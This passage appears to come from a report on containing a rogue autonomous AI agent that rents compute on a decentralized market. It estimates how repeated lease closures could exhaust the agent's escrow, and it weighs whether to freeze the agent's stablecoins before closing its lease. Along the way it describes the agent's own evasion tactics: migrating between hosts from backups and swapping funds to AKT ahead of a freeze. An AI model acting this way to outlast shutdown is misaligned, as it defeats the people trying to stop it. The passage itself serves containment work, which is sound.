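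If the tenant had $1,080 in escrow, it would have about 29 days' rent left after the first closure. Closing each new lease after two days would force the tenant to move about 15 times before the money ran out. Any of these moves could fail, for example because a backup was missing or suitable processors were scarce. If each move had a one-in-ten chance of failing permanently, the tenant would have about a 21% chance of surviving all 15. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but the calculation shows why repeated closures can work even if any one closure probably wouldn't.

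The order matters because either action may alert the agent. If the host closes the lease first, an agent that understands why may exchange all its stablecoins for AKT before an issuer can freeze them. If the issuer freezes the stablecoins first, the agent has only its deposit and whatever it holds elsewhere when the host closes the lease. The outsider should therefore seek the freeze first if it can get one within hours.

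If the workload is attacking someone, the host should disconnect it immediately, even though the tenant may then move its money. The host's logs could also help the outsider obtain the freeze, because evidence of an attack would give police stronger grounds for a request to Tether than a record of rent payments would.
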